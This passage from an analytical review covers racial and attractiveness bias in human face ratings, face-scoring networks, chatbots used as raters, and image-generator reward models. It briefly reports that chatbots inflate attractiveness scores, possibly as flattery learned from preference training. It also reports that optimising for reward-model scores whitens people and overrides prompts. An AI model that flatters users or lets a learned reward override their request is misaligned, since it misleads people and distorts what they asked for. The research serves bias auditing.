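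Koizumi and colleagues, from the cosmetics company Shiseido and Nagoya University, made much smaller changes, small enough to occur in one person within a day. They surveyed 1,200 to 1,518 people in each of Japan, China and Italy. Reducing the lightness of an average Japanese woman's face by about 4% cut the share of Japanese people who found her attractive from 37.5% to 13.8%. In China, the share fell from 52.1% to 41.9% for a Chinese woman's face. In Italy, it fell from 38.0% to 35.2% for a Caucasian woman's face, a difference that could be due to chance. Men's faces showed the same pattern, with a smaller drop in Japan.

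This fits the cultural difference that Zhan and colleagues found between East Asian and Western European men. However, participants in each country saw only one average face of each sex, and these faces differed between countries, including in their original skin. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the contrast came from the raters and how much from the pictures.

Studies that compare different people are harder to interpret. In *Intra-group differences in skin tone influence evaluative and perceptual face processing* (2024), Amd asked 305 Melanesian and Polynesian students to rate 32 faces from a photographic database. Among the men whom earlier raters had found attractive, the students preferred those with lighter skin. That comparison involved only four lighter and four darker faces, which could also have differed in their eyes, jaws or hair. Separating the effect of skin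 tone from the effects of other features would have required more faces, because adding raters would only have given a more precise measure of the students' opinions of these eight men.

### Status, health and familiarity

People may learn a preference for lighter skin from its association with social status. *If You're Light You're Alright* (Hunter, 2002) traces skin-colour hierarchies to European colonialism and slavery, and treats light skin as a form of social capital that affects women's education, income and marriages. If this account is right, the preference should be strongest where light skin has brought status, and people with darker skin should often share it.

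The American and Mexican results fit these predictions. Black interviewers gave lower ratings to people with African features, and the difference was largest in the South. The Mexican raters, most of them Mestizo, preferred light-skinned versions of the same men. These results don't show how the raters acquired their preferences. The South, for example, differs from the West in the size of its Black population as well as in its history of slavery.

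The health account is based on the fact that skin colour changes with a person's condition. Yellow pigments from fruit and vegetables build up in the skin, and oxygen-rich blood makes it redder. If people evolved to notice such signs, people in every population should prefer healthy-looking colour, and their preferences should depend more on shifts in yellowness and redness than on differences in ancestry.

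*Cross-cultural effects of color, but not morphological masculinity, on perceived attractiveness* (Stephen, Scott and colleagues, 2012) measured the skin colour of 34 White men in the United Kingdom and 41 Black men in South Africa. Women in both countries then rated photographs of the men. Both groups of women preferred yellower and somewhat darker skin in men of their own ethnicity, although the South African women gave lower scores to very dark and very light faces. These results are evidence against a universal preference for lighter skin. They support the health account less strongly, because the researchers didn't alter the photographs and only 12 to 20 women provided each set of ratings.

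Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues tested a different biological idea, that women prefer darker skin in men because testosterone darkens it. Their raters preferred lighter skin, which counts against that idea. The researchers conclude that the results strongly support social learning. But the raters also judged lighter skin healthier. They may have found it attractive because it looked healthy, or thought it looked healthy because they already admired it.

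Familiarity may lead people to like skin that resembles their own. In *A Research Brief*, Brown, Bennett and colleagues (2003) found that Black male students were most attracted to women with their own skin colour. If this preference were the main influence on Add Health's ratings, Black interviewers should have penalised African features less than White interviewers did, but they penalised them more.

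Alternatively, people may notice finer differences among faces of a kind they see often. Taddess and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for why Black interviewers' scores varied more with African similarity. It would also explain why, in the study by Stephen and colleagues, skin colour predicted ratings only when women judged men of their own ethnicity. But it can't explain why American interviewers preferred European features while the women in Stephen and colleagues' study preferred darker skin. Familiarity may affect how strongly people react to skin tone without determining which tones they like.

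Some evidence suggests that these preferences can weaken. In *African American body image*, African Americans reported high acceptance of African skin colour, facial features and hair, and women's ratings depended partly on what they had learned about race. People may endorse such features in a questionnaire but still give lower ratings to people who have them. Tastes may also have changed since Add Health's fourth round in 2008.

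A learned association between skin tone and status is the best available explanation for the penalty in the American survey, since there is little reason to expect a health cue to disappear in the West. Health may still influence reactions to smaller changes in colour. A model trained on the ratings learns the same link between skin tone and score whatever the cause.

### What more raters add

Suppose people rate two versions of one photograph that differ only in skin tone. The average person in the population scores the darker version 0.3 points lower. Individual gaps vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.5, because of noise and private taste. With $n$ raters, the mean gap is still 0.3 points on average, but its standard error is $1.5/\sqrt{n}$. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the darker version gets the higher mean this often:

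| Number of raters | Chance that the darker version scores higher |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% |

Adding raters makes the label more precise, but it also makes the darker version of a face almost certain to get the lower rating. Averaging doesn't remove the bias because it is part of the taste that raters share.

Averaging would have the same effect in the American data. African genetic similarity accounts for about 2% of the variation in one interviewer's ratings of Black respondents. If shared taste makes up 35% of that variation, as in the earlier example, genetic similarity would account for 2/35, or about 6%, of the variation in labels averaged over a very large pool. The penalty would be easier for a model to learn from these labels than from any single interviewer's scores.

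A more diverse pool of raters reduces bias only if the new raters don't share it. Replacing some of Add Health's White interviewers with Black ones would probably have increased the penalty for darker skin. A developer who checked for bias by comparing the average scores that Black and White interviewers gave Black respondents would have found no significant difference.

Adjusting scores by race wouldn't solve the problem either. Distributional parity requires a model's scores to have the same distribution in every demographic group. The interviewers' average score for Black respondents was only 0.094 standard deviations below their average for White respondents. Raising every Black respondent's score by that amount would close the gap, but it wouldn't change the difference of 0.52 between Black respondents with low and high African similarity.

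A defender of averaging could reply that the label is meant only to describe what people prefer, so if people prefer lighter skin, an accurate label has to include that preference. This is a good reply for research. Taddess and colleagues could document the penalty only because nobody had removed it from the ratings.

But the average may misrepresent people's preferences. If the relationship among Black respondents held across races, the gap between Black and White respondents would be about eight times as large as the one in the ratings, though this estimate is uncertain because it extends the trend far beyond the range of most Black respondents. Taddess and colleagues suggest that interviewers, consciously or not, avoided giving Black people lower scores overall but still penalised African features within the group. Alternatively, interviewers may simply have compared each person with others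 of the same race.

Dating app behaviour gives some support to the idea that interviewers held back. Taddess and colleagues cite an analysis that placed White users at the 53rd percentile of desirability on average and Black users at the 40th. That gap is equivalent to about 0.33 standard deviations, more than three times the gap in the survey. The app gap could also reflect education, income and differences in who uses the app. Still, a label that accurately records interviewers' ratings may poorly describe whom people choose to date.

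The ratings also reflect the tastes of the people who gave them. Add Health's interviewers were 51 years old on average, 83% were women, and most had at least some college education. Their average rating can't be used to measure what young people on a dating app find attractive without evidence that the two groups agree.

Raters' preferences, even when accurately described, don't justify ranking a darker-skinned applicant lower. Among Black Americans, low attractiveness ratings are already associated with much lower earnings, so an employer who used such scores could deepen that disadvantage. And if people learn their preferences partly from the faces they see rewarded, a system built to predict those preferences could help create them by promoting lighter-skinned faces.

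## Tests of models trained to score faces

Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, concluded that face-scoring models strengthen the bias in the ratings they are trained on. Their figures are more consistent with models copying the bias, at least for the gap between Black and Caucasian faces.

Hamel and Busch trained one network on SCUT-FBP5500 and another on MEBeauty, after converting both sets of labels to a scale from 0 to 1. Each network started as ResNet-152, pretrained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and cropped every photograph to the face. The networks' typical errors on new faces from their own datasets were 0.09 (SCUT-FBP5500) and 0.11 (MEBeauty). When each network was tested on the other dataset, the errors rose to 0.15 and 0.17, so each predicted its own raters'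 scores much better than those of the other dataset's raters.

Both networks then scored the faces in FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs with roughly equal numbers of people from seven racial groups. A face detector failed on 2,015 of the 86,744 photographs, leaving 84,729.

| Group in FairFace | Mean score, SCUT-trained network | Mean score, MEBeauty-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Middle Eastern | 0.500 | 0.555 |
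| Indian | 0.493 | 0.550 |
| White | 0.479 | 0.556 |
| Hispanic | 0.479 | 0.548 |
| East Asian | 0.470 | 0.563 |
| Black | 0.460 | 0.525 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.455 | 0.547 |

Hamel and Busch tested distributional parity by checking each pair of groups for a statistically significant difference in scores. Only 1 of the 21 pairs passed with the SCUT-trained network, and only 2 passed with the MEBeauty-trained one. They had expected MEBeauty's wider range of faces to produce a fairer model.

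The two networks also ranked the groups differently on the same photographs, with East Asian faces first in one ranking and fifth in the other. This is a problem for anyone who uses a single face-scoring model to measure attractiveness. To score computer-generated faces for attractiveness, Wei and colleagues combined four models trained on three datasets. The combination did better on these faces than any of the four models alone.

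### Significant and large

The result of this parity test depends on the number of photographs as well as the size of the gap between two groups. FairFace has about 12,000 usable photographs per group on average. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.1, a statistically significant gap, which fails the test, can be as small as 0.003, or about a hundredth of a point on SCUT-FBP5500's original five-point scale. With 20 photographs per group, even the pair with the largest gap in the table would usually pass.

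The size of the gaps between groups is more informative. For the SCUT-trained network, the group means run from 0.455 to 0.500, a range of 0.18 points on the five-point scale. Dividing Hamel and Busch's Kruskal–Wallis $H$ statistic by the number of photographs gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation in the ranking is between groups rather than within them. This is 1,676/84,729, or about 2%, for the SCUT-trained network and nearly the same for the MEBeauty-trained network.

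### Reproduction or amplification

Hamel and Busch describe the bias as "exacerbated" on FairFace and take this as a sign that the models may amplify society's biases. Kumar and Varshney (2026) repeat the claim in *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, a review for surgeons. But FairFace has no attractiveness ratings, so the gaps in the networks' scores can't be compared with gaps in human ratings of the same faces.

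The gaps between groups were no larger on FairFace than on MEBeauty. The SCUT-trained network scored Black faces 0.09 below Caucasian faces on MEBeauty, but only 0.02 below White faces on FairFace. Differences between groups accounted for about 9% of the variation in its ranking on MEBeauty, compared with 2% on FairFace. FairFace includes young children, whereas the youngest people in SCUT-FBP5500 are 15, so some of the network's FairFace scores are extrapolations. Having equal numbers of photographs from each group also doesn't ensure that the groups are alike in age, expression or lighting.

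MEBeauty allows a better test because it has human ratings. Hamel and Busch report the SCUT-trained network's mean prediction and mean error (prediction minus label) for each group, so subtracting the error from the prediction gives the group's mean label.

| Group in MEBeauty | Mean label | Mean prediction | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Caucasian | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
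| Indian | 0.62 | 0.60 | −0.02 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Asian | 0.58 | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| Black | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.04 |

The raters scored Black faces 0.10 lower than Caucasian faces, or about 0.9 points on MEBeauty's ten-point scale. The network reproduced this gap without amplifying it: its gap was 0.09, the same within rounding error. The gap between Asian and Caucasian faces grew from 0.04 in the ratings to 0.09 in the predictions, but the network scored Middle Eastern faces slightly above Caucasian faces, where the raters had scored them slightly below. The range of group means was 0.11 in the ratings and 0.10 in the predictions.

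The match for Black faces is odd, because SCUT-FBP5500 contains no Black people, so the network can't have learned its raters' opinion of them. It may have learned from Asian and Caucasian faces that lighter skin gets higher scores, which would fit the preference for lighter skin that Zhan and colleagues found among East Asian men. Or MEBeauty's photographs of Black people may differ in lighting or expression in ways that lower scores from both people and networks.

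The gap almost disappeared in the reverse test. SCUT-FBP5500's raters scored Caucasian faces 0.03 higher than Asian faces on average, while the MEBeauty-trained network scored Asian faces higher by less than 0.005. Hamel and Busch count this as a failure of parity too, because the difference was statistically significant. Their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen Asian face outscored a randomly chosen Caucasian face about 52% of the time.

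These comparisons involve two different rater pools, so they can't show how training itself affects a gap. Measuring that effect would require comparing labels and predictions on unseen faces from the network's own dataset. Hamel and Busch don't report such results by group, and MEBeauty might be too small to provide reliable ones. They set aside a ninth of it for testing, or about 280 faces. If the test set had the same mix as the full dataset, only about 34 of those faces would be Black.

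A model can reproduce the gap between two groups' average labels exactly and still increase inequality among the people it selects. Suppose two equally large groups have average labels half a standard deviation apart, and a model predicts both averages correctly but captures only half of the variation within each group. Its scores vary less within each group than the labels do, so the same gap in points grows from 0.5 to 0.71 standard deviations. The lower-scoring group would make up 29% of the top tenth by label, but only 22% of the top tenth by prediction. A developer who uses a model to select people therefore needs to compare each group's share of those selected, as well as the group averages.

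### Parity for a model of opinions

Hamel and Busch defend parity between every pair of groups on the grounds that even slight disparities can do outsized harm to marginalised people. They also test for error parity, which requires the model's errors to have the same distribution in every group. The two standards conflict whenever raters score the groups differently. If $\bar p$ is a group's mean prediction, $\bar y$ its mean label and $\bar e$ its mean error, then for groups A and B

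$$\bar e_A - \bar e_B = (\bar p_A - \bar p_B) - (\bar y_A - \bar y_B)$$

If a model's mean predictions for two groups are equal, its mean errors must differ by as much as the mean labels do. On SCUT-FBP5500, the MEBeauty-trained network's mean predictions for Asian and Caucasian faces were nearly equal, so it overestimated Asian faces by 0.072 and Caucasian faces by 0.038. Hamel and Busch treat this difference as further evidence of bias, but the errors could have been equal only if the network had reproduced the raters' preference for the Caucasian faces.

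Error parity, meaning equal prediction error across groups, is a better standard than equal scores for a model that describes opinions. Requiring the model to give every group the same scores would make its output misrepresent the raters' opinions.

Hamel and Busch worry mainly about other uses, such as screening actors and choosing profile pictures. In those uses, who gets an opportunity depends on the score, so equal score distributions are easier to defend.

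Kumar and Varshney consider equal accuracy across groups more important than equal average scores. They imagine a model that equalises the averages by overrating underrepresented groups but recognises their facial features less precisely, and argue that it couldn't serve patients in those groups well. Their argument is convincing for locating the bridge of a nose, which has a right answer, but a model that scores attractiveness can be equally accurate for every group and still reproduce all of the raters' prejudice.

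They also warn that equal averages may conflict with a culture's own standards of beauty, and suggest judging a model built for one country's patients by local norms. Developers can train for more equal performance across groups, as *FairViT-GAN* (2025) does on SCUT-FBP5500, but they first have to decide what should be equal.

### Editing the faces

In *Analyzing VGG-19's Bias in Facial Beauty Prediction*, Fernandes, Soares and Arantes (2024) trained a network on 6,848 rated photographs from four datasets. Its predictions correlated at 0.86 with the labels of unseen faces. To isolate the effect of face shape, they then made more feminine and more masculine versions of 100 other faces by shifting each face's shape towards the average woman's or the average man's.

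The network gave higher scores to the feminine versions of both men's and women's faces. The differences were small, about 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but consistent across faces. Fernandes and colleagues had expected masculine men to score higher. They conclude that such models can learn human preferences without anyone specifying them. However, no people rated the edited faces, so the experiment can't show whether femininity affected the network's scores more or less than it would have affected its raters' scores. SCUT-FBP5500 supplied 5,500 of the training photographs, so the tastes of young Asian adults probably dominated the result.

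### Chatbots as raters

General-purpose chatbots can also score faces, although nobody trained them on averaged attractiveness labels for that purpose. They learn from huge numbers of images and accompanying texts, and later from people's preferences between answers. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.20. Newer models have since appeared. All the authors work for Qoves, a firm that sells beauty advice.

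They used the London Set, 102 photographs of people with neutral expressions, the same set that Fernandes and colleagues edited. According to *faceratings*, faux's documentation page for the data, 2,513 people gave 256,326 ratings, so each person rated every face. Ratings ran from 1 (much less attractive than average) to 7 (much more attractive than average).

The chatbots saw one face at a time, with no memory of the others. Because a chatbot's answers vary, the researchers asked each one repeatedly and averaged its scores. They used the Spearman–Brown formula to find how many rounds would make the average reliable. GPT and Claude each needed 6 rounds, Gemini needed 9 and Grok needed 41.

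The table's last column combines differences that Grandas and colleagues report separately. Gemini scored West Asian faces 0.70 points below White faces and 0.80 below Black faces, so it scored Black faces 0.10 points above White faces. It was also 0.37 points more favourable to Black faces, relative to White faces, than people were, which means that people scored Black faces about 0.27 points below White faces.

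| | Mean score | Correlation with the average human ranking | Men's scores minus women's | Black faces' scores minus White faces' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 0.59 | −0.65 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.74–0.76 | −0.22 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.74–0.76 | −0.22 | +0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.74–0.76 | −0.14 | +0.10 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.58 | −0.12 | +0.09 |

Two people's rankings of the faces correlated at only 0.35 on average, while one person's ranking correlated at 0.59 with the average of everyone else's. Three of the chatbots were closer to the average than a typical person was. They also correlated with individuals at 0.43 to 0.46, slightly higher than individuals correlated with one another. Both results occur because an average contains little private taste. A chatbot that correlates at 0.75 with the average should correlate at about 0.75 × 0.59,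 or 0.44, with a single person.

The comparison favours the chatbots, because the researchers averaged repeated scores from each chatbot to reduce inconsistency but had only one rating per face from each person. Reversing the Spearman–Brown correction shows roughly how well a single set of chatbot scores would correlate with the human average. The correlation would be about 0.68 for GPT or Claude and 0.64 for Gemini, both above a typical person's 0.59, but only about 0.34 for Grok.

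The chatbots' rankings correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.86, far more closely than two people's rankings did. A developer who replaced a pool of human raters with several chatbots would therefore get less variety of opinion than they might expect from the number of chatbots.

### Inflated scores and an earlier test

The chatbots gave much higher scores than people did and never gave a 1. This hardly affects a ranking, but it matters to someone who asks how attractive they are and gets a single number. Grandas and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have taught chatbots to flatter, or that safety measures discourage low scores. They didn't test either explanation.

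The human scores weren't obviously better calibrated than the chatbots'. If 4 means average, people rated the typical face almost a point below average, while GPT, Claude and Gemini rated it about half a point above. Either could be right about these 102 faces, depending on who is counted in the average. The exact question the human raters answered is also unknown, so the chatbots may have answered a slightly different one.

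Kramer (2025) found weaker agreement in *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* that ChatGPT and 63 people rated 40 White faces, and that ChatGPT's scores correlated at about 0.52 with the human average. When ChatGPT rated the faces again, its two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, compared with 0.74 for people. Kramer tested an earlier version of ChatGPT, but the difference from the later study may not reflect progress, because with only 40 faces, a measured correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.25 to 0.72.

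Kramer also tested for racial bias by pairing the highest-rated faces of one racial group with the lowest-rated faces of another. ChatGPT chose the face that people had rated higher in 58 of 60 pairs, across judgments of attractiveness, dominance and trustworthiness. Kramer acknowledges that this rules out only an extreme bias. If two faces are 3 points apart in human ratings, a half-point penalty for one group won't change which face ChatGPT chooses.

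### Accuracy and the racial gap

Grandas and colleagues' comparison can detect smaller differences, but it includes only 13 Black faces. Their estimates of how much more the chatbots favoured Black faces range from 0.34 to 0.44 points, but the true figures could plausibly be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.7. None of the chatbots clearly scored Black faces higher than White ones.

GPT, Claude and Gemini lowered their scores for older faces by about as much as people did, 0.04 points per year. A general tendency to use less of the scale would have shrunk this effect too, so it doesn't explain the smaller gaps. Grandas and colleagues suggest a plausible but untested explanation, which is that training on human preferences suppresses the socially sensitive differences, those by sex and ethnicity, but not differences by age.

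Whether this makes the chatbots better or worse depends on what they are supposed to predict. If the target is the opinion of these 2,513 people, the chatbots are wrong about Black faces by at least a third of a point relative to White faces. If the target is a score that doesn't vary with race on average, the chatbots are closer to it than the raters are. If the target is the opinion of some wider population, nobody can tell from these data whether the chatbots or the raters are closer, because the London Set doesn't record its raters' ethnicity.

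Removing the racial gap from a model's scores would barely change their correlation with the average human ratings, which is the usual measure of accuracy. Suppose a model copied the human averages exactly, except that it added 0.37 points to the score of each of the 13 Black faces to remove the gap. If the averages have a standard deviation of 0.8, the model's scores would still correlate with them at about 0.99.

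Looks would still influence a chatbot's other judgments if the gap were removed from the scores. In Kramer's experiment, ChatGPT judged the more attractive of two people to be more intelligent, sociable or confident in 92.5% of comparisons. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) found that attractiveness had a stronger effect on chatbots' judgments of women than of men, and a weaker one for Asian and Black people.

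None of these experiments changed a person's skin tone while keeping the rest of the face the same, so they can't detect colorism, which can exist even when average scores are equal.

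## Tests of reward models for image generators

Developers of reward models for image generators don't ask raters how attractive the people in the pictures are, but looks affect the scores anyway. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces this effect from human rankings to reward models, and then to the pictures that generators make with the help of those models.

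### Ranking faces by quality

The researchers recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked the faces in 20 sets of four. The instructions described every face as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA. Some participants ranked the pictures by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Participants then rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 100.

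The main test compared only the two real photographs in each set. Neither contains generation errors, so someone judging fidelity should have little reason to favour the more attractive person. Yet participants tended to give a higher rank to the face they found more attractive, whether the instruction mentioned fidelity (p = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). They also tended to rank faces they rated as more trustworthy higher, though the evidence was weaker. This fits the halo effect that Gulati and colleagues studied.

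Asking about fidelity reduced the effect of attractiveness but didn't remove it, and the evidence for the reduction is weak. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056. The size of the reduction is also very uncertain because the study split only 47 people between two instructions.

The order of the tasks could have inflated the main effect, because someone who has just ranked a face first may want to be consistent and so rate it as more attractive. Attractive celebrities may also have better-lit photographs. The researchers checked that none of the real photographs had CelebA's "blurry" tag, but this doesn't rule out differences in lighting or make-up.

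### A simulated leaderboard

Developers often compare image generators on leaderboards such as LMArena, where a user enters a prompt, sees pictures from two generators and picks one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If competitors A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected chance of winning is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. After each match, A's rating changes by $K(W - E_A)$, where $W$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets how fast ratings move. An unexpected win therefore raises a rating more than an expected one. Mannering and colleagues used $K = 64$, so when two equally rated opponents meet, the winner gains 32 points and the loser drops 32.

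The researchers treated real photographs and generated faces as two competitors, each starting with a rating of 1500, and fed participants' choices into the rating formula in 10,000 random orders. One simulation matched less attractive real faces with more attractive generated ones, and the other did the reverse.

| | Less attractive real faces | More attractive real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attractiveness, real faces | 34.1 | 63.5 |
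| Mean attractiveness, generated faces | 67.9 | 53.7 |
| Final Elo, real faces | 1438 | 1506 |
| Final Elo, generated faces | 1562 | 1494 |
| Implied win rate of generated faces | 67% | 48% |

Attractive generated faces led by about 124 Elo points, while attractive real faces led by only 12. The comparison looks lopsided because the attractiveness gap was 33.8 points in the first simulation and 9.8 in the second. A straight line through the two results gives about 3.1 Elo points for each point of attractiveness, plus a lead of 19 Elo points for generated faces when both sides are equally attractive. If the relationship is a straight line, real faces that are 33.8 points more attractive would lead by about 86 Elo points. Two results aren't enough to establish that, but Elo did tend to rise with attractiveness when the researchers repeated the simulation with a range of gaps.

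The researchers report a standard error of 0.6 points, but this covers only variation from the random order of the matches, so a different 47 people could have produced a quite different lead. The fidelity instruction also made little difference here. Attractive generated faces led by 117 points with it and by 131 with the aesthetic instruction, which correspond to win rates of about 66% and 68%.

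The estimated lead of 19 at equal attractiveness suggests that participants hardly noticed a difference in fidelity between real and generated faces. The simulation therefore shows that attractiveness can decide a contest between pictures of similar visible quality, not that it outweighs obvious flaws. Mannering and colleagues present the result as a possible weakness of leaderboards rather than a measurement of how distorted LMArena is, and LMArena's users also request many pictures without faces.

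### How reward models score attractive faces

To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 CelebA-HQ faces with a program that strengthens or weakens one CelebA attribute at a time. They edited each face for 40 attributes at four random strengths, producing 16,000 pictures. Each reward model scored the pictures with the caption "a photo of a face", and the researchers correlated the scores with the strength of each edit.

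"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 attributes in four of the five models trained on human preferences: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). In ImageReward, the fifth, it ranked fourth at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five attributes for CLIP, a general image-text matching model that underlies several of the others, so the link with attractiveness seems to come mainly from preference training.

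The questions put to raters may explain part of the difference between the models.

| Reward model | What its raters considered | Correlation with "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Personal aesthetic appeal, match to the prompt, image quality | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Which picture they personally preferred | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Aesthetics, match to the prompt, coherence | 0.52 |
| ImageReward | Match to the prompt, fidelity, harmlessness | 0.30 |

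ImageReward's raters got the least instruction about personal taste, and they also scored each picture on separate qualities before ranking it. Scoring first may have slowed them down and directed their attention to the picture rather than the person in it. But the models differ in their training pictures and network design too, so four correlations can't isolate the effect of the question raters were asked.

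The editing program learned what "attractive" means from CelebA's tags, which correlate with youth and make-up, so making a face more "attractive" may also change its apparent age or the quality of the picture. Real photographs avoid this problem. HPSv3's scores for them correlated at 0.35 with both CelebA-HQ's "attractive" tag and SCUT-FBP5500's beauty scores, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in its scores. HPSv3 is the best model for this check because its training data included real photographs.

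One pair of pictures suggests that a reward model can favor an attractive face despite visible flaws in the image. The simulated leaderboard couldn't show this for people. The researchers made an attractive face with Stable Diffusion v1.5, a generator from 2022, and a similar but unattractive face with GPT-Image-2, from 2026. The Stable Diffusion face had misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, but PickScore, HPSv2.1, MPS and ImageReward all scored it higher.

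### Correcting the scores

Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt asks for it. They trained a network to predict attractiveness from CelebA's tags and SCUT-FBP5500's scores, then adjusted each reward score $S$ using the predicted attractiveness $A$:

$$\hat S = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

They chose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to keep $\hat S$ close to $S$ while reducing the mutual information between $\hat S$ and $A$, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They tested this on pictures from five generators, using 1,000 from each to fit the correction and 9,000 to test it. Across four reward models, the correlations between score and predicted attractiveness ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

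This correction helps a developer choose among pictures from one generator, but it wouldn't correct a leaderboard. The researchers fitted it separately for each generator. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the mutual information, so the best $\beta_1$ is $-\beta_0$ times the mean of $A$, which keeps the average score unchanged. A generator that makes more attractive faces than its rivals would therefore keep its whole advantage in average score. Removing that advantage would require the same correction for every generator.

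The correction also depends on whose ratings trained the attractiveness predictor. If the beauty standards of people other than those raters influenced a reward model, the predictor could miss that influence, which would then remain in the adjusted scores.

### Optimising pictures for a higher score

Reward models can change pictures as well as rank them. An image generator starts from noise, a long list of random numbers, and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. Different noise gives a different picture. In reward-guided optimisation of the kind Abdel Magid and colleagues studied, a program leaves the generator alone and adjusts the noise. It generates a picture, scores it, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the score fastest, makes that change and starts again:

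$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon}\big[\lambda R(G(\varepsilon_t, p), p) + C(\varepsilon_t)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise at step $t$, $p$ the prompt, $G$ the generator and $R$ the reward model. The step size is $\eta$, $\lambda$ is the weight on the reward, and $C$ is a term that regularises the noise. Abdel Magid and colleagues ran 100 steps for each picture.

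The researchers tested whether optimising a generator's noise for a higher reward-model score would change the race of the person shown when the prompt didn't mention race. Their prompts named 15 occupations, as in "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators often produce little variety from such prompts, so the researchers first searched for noise that gave, for example, a Black female doctor. They then optimised that noise for a higher score. To classify race before and after, they used CLIP to compare each picture with photographs of people who had reported their own race.

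After optimisation with HPS or ImageReward, the classifier labelled more than 80% of the pictures of Black people as White. Of all the pictures that started as non-White, 89% became White with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Pictures of White people nearly always stayed White.

When the researchers changed the starting noise to lower the score, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward more of the other pictures became pictures of Black people. If the noise were so fragile that any disturbance returned the generator to its usual output, the results wouldn't depend on whether the score was rising or falling, so fragility is unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, HPS is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, so optimising for it may affect a CLIP-based classifier more than it would affect a human viewer.

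Some of this bias may not come from raters' tastes. Abdel Magid and colleagues also found that reward models tended to score women higher in occupations where more of the workers are women. The models may have learned what a typical nurse or pilot looks like and rewarded pictures that match. Optimising for CLIP, which had no preference training, still changed more than a third of non-White people to White. But learning what typical workers look like can't explain why HPS and ImageReward ranked White faces highest across matched sets of pictures, even with prompts such as "dishonest".

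The ranking of races also depends on the test. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, generated pictures of people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, then scored them against prompts that said only "a person". They converted the scores into shares, so that equal treatment would give each group 14.3%. HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest share, about 10%, and Middle Eastern people the highest, about 17%. The two audits used different pictures and prompts, and the pictures compared in each can differ in more than race, so neither ranking should count as a fixed property of the model.

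The gender gap in scores can reverse between versions of one model. Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations above women on average, while HPSv2.1 scored women 0.10 higher than men. The two versions have different training data. Anyone auditing "HPS" therefore needs to state which version they tested.

Optimisation can also override what a user asks for. Mannering and colleagues used HPSv2.1 to optimise pictures for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". With the generator PixArt-α, average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score rose even though the pictures matched the prompt less well, which the score is supposed to take into account.

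### Lighter and darker versions of one face

Changing a person's race in a generated picture also changes hair and facial features, so Abdel Magid and colleagues' results don't isolate colorism. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) changed only skin lightness. The experiment used 210 real photographs and 54 generated faces, each in seven versions, from darker through unedited to lighter. Four models scored every version with the prompt "a photo".

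On the real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore gave their highest scores near the unedited version and lower scores as the skin was made lighter or darker. To check whether skin mattered, Xu made the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, and scores fell about as much. These two models therefore seem to respond to the alteration itself rather than to skin tone.

Xu calls this a preference for fidelity, but the name fits LAION-Aesthetics better than PickScore, which gave higher scores to strongly blurred photographs. The other two models didn't show the pattern clearly, since ImageReward's response was too weak to distinguish from chance and HPSv2's scores barely moved.

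Small differences in score can still matter when a developer generates several pictures and keeps the highest-scoring one. Xu simulated this with four pictures and measured how far the choice shifted skin tone, using an angle calculated from skin colour. Negative numbers mean darker skin, and 26 degrees is roughly one step on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale of skin types.

| Model | Shift on generated faces | Shift on real faces |
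|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −26.1° | +0.2° (not significant) |
| HPSv2 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| PickScore | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| ImageReward | −0.2° (not significant) | −1.3° (not significant) |

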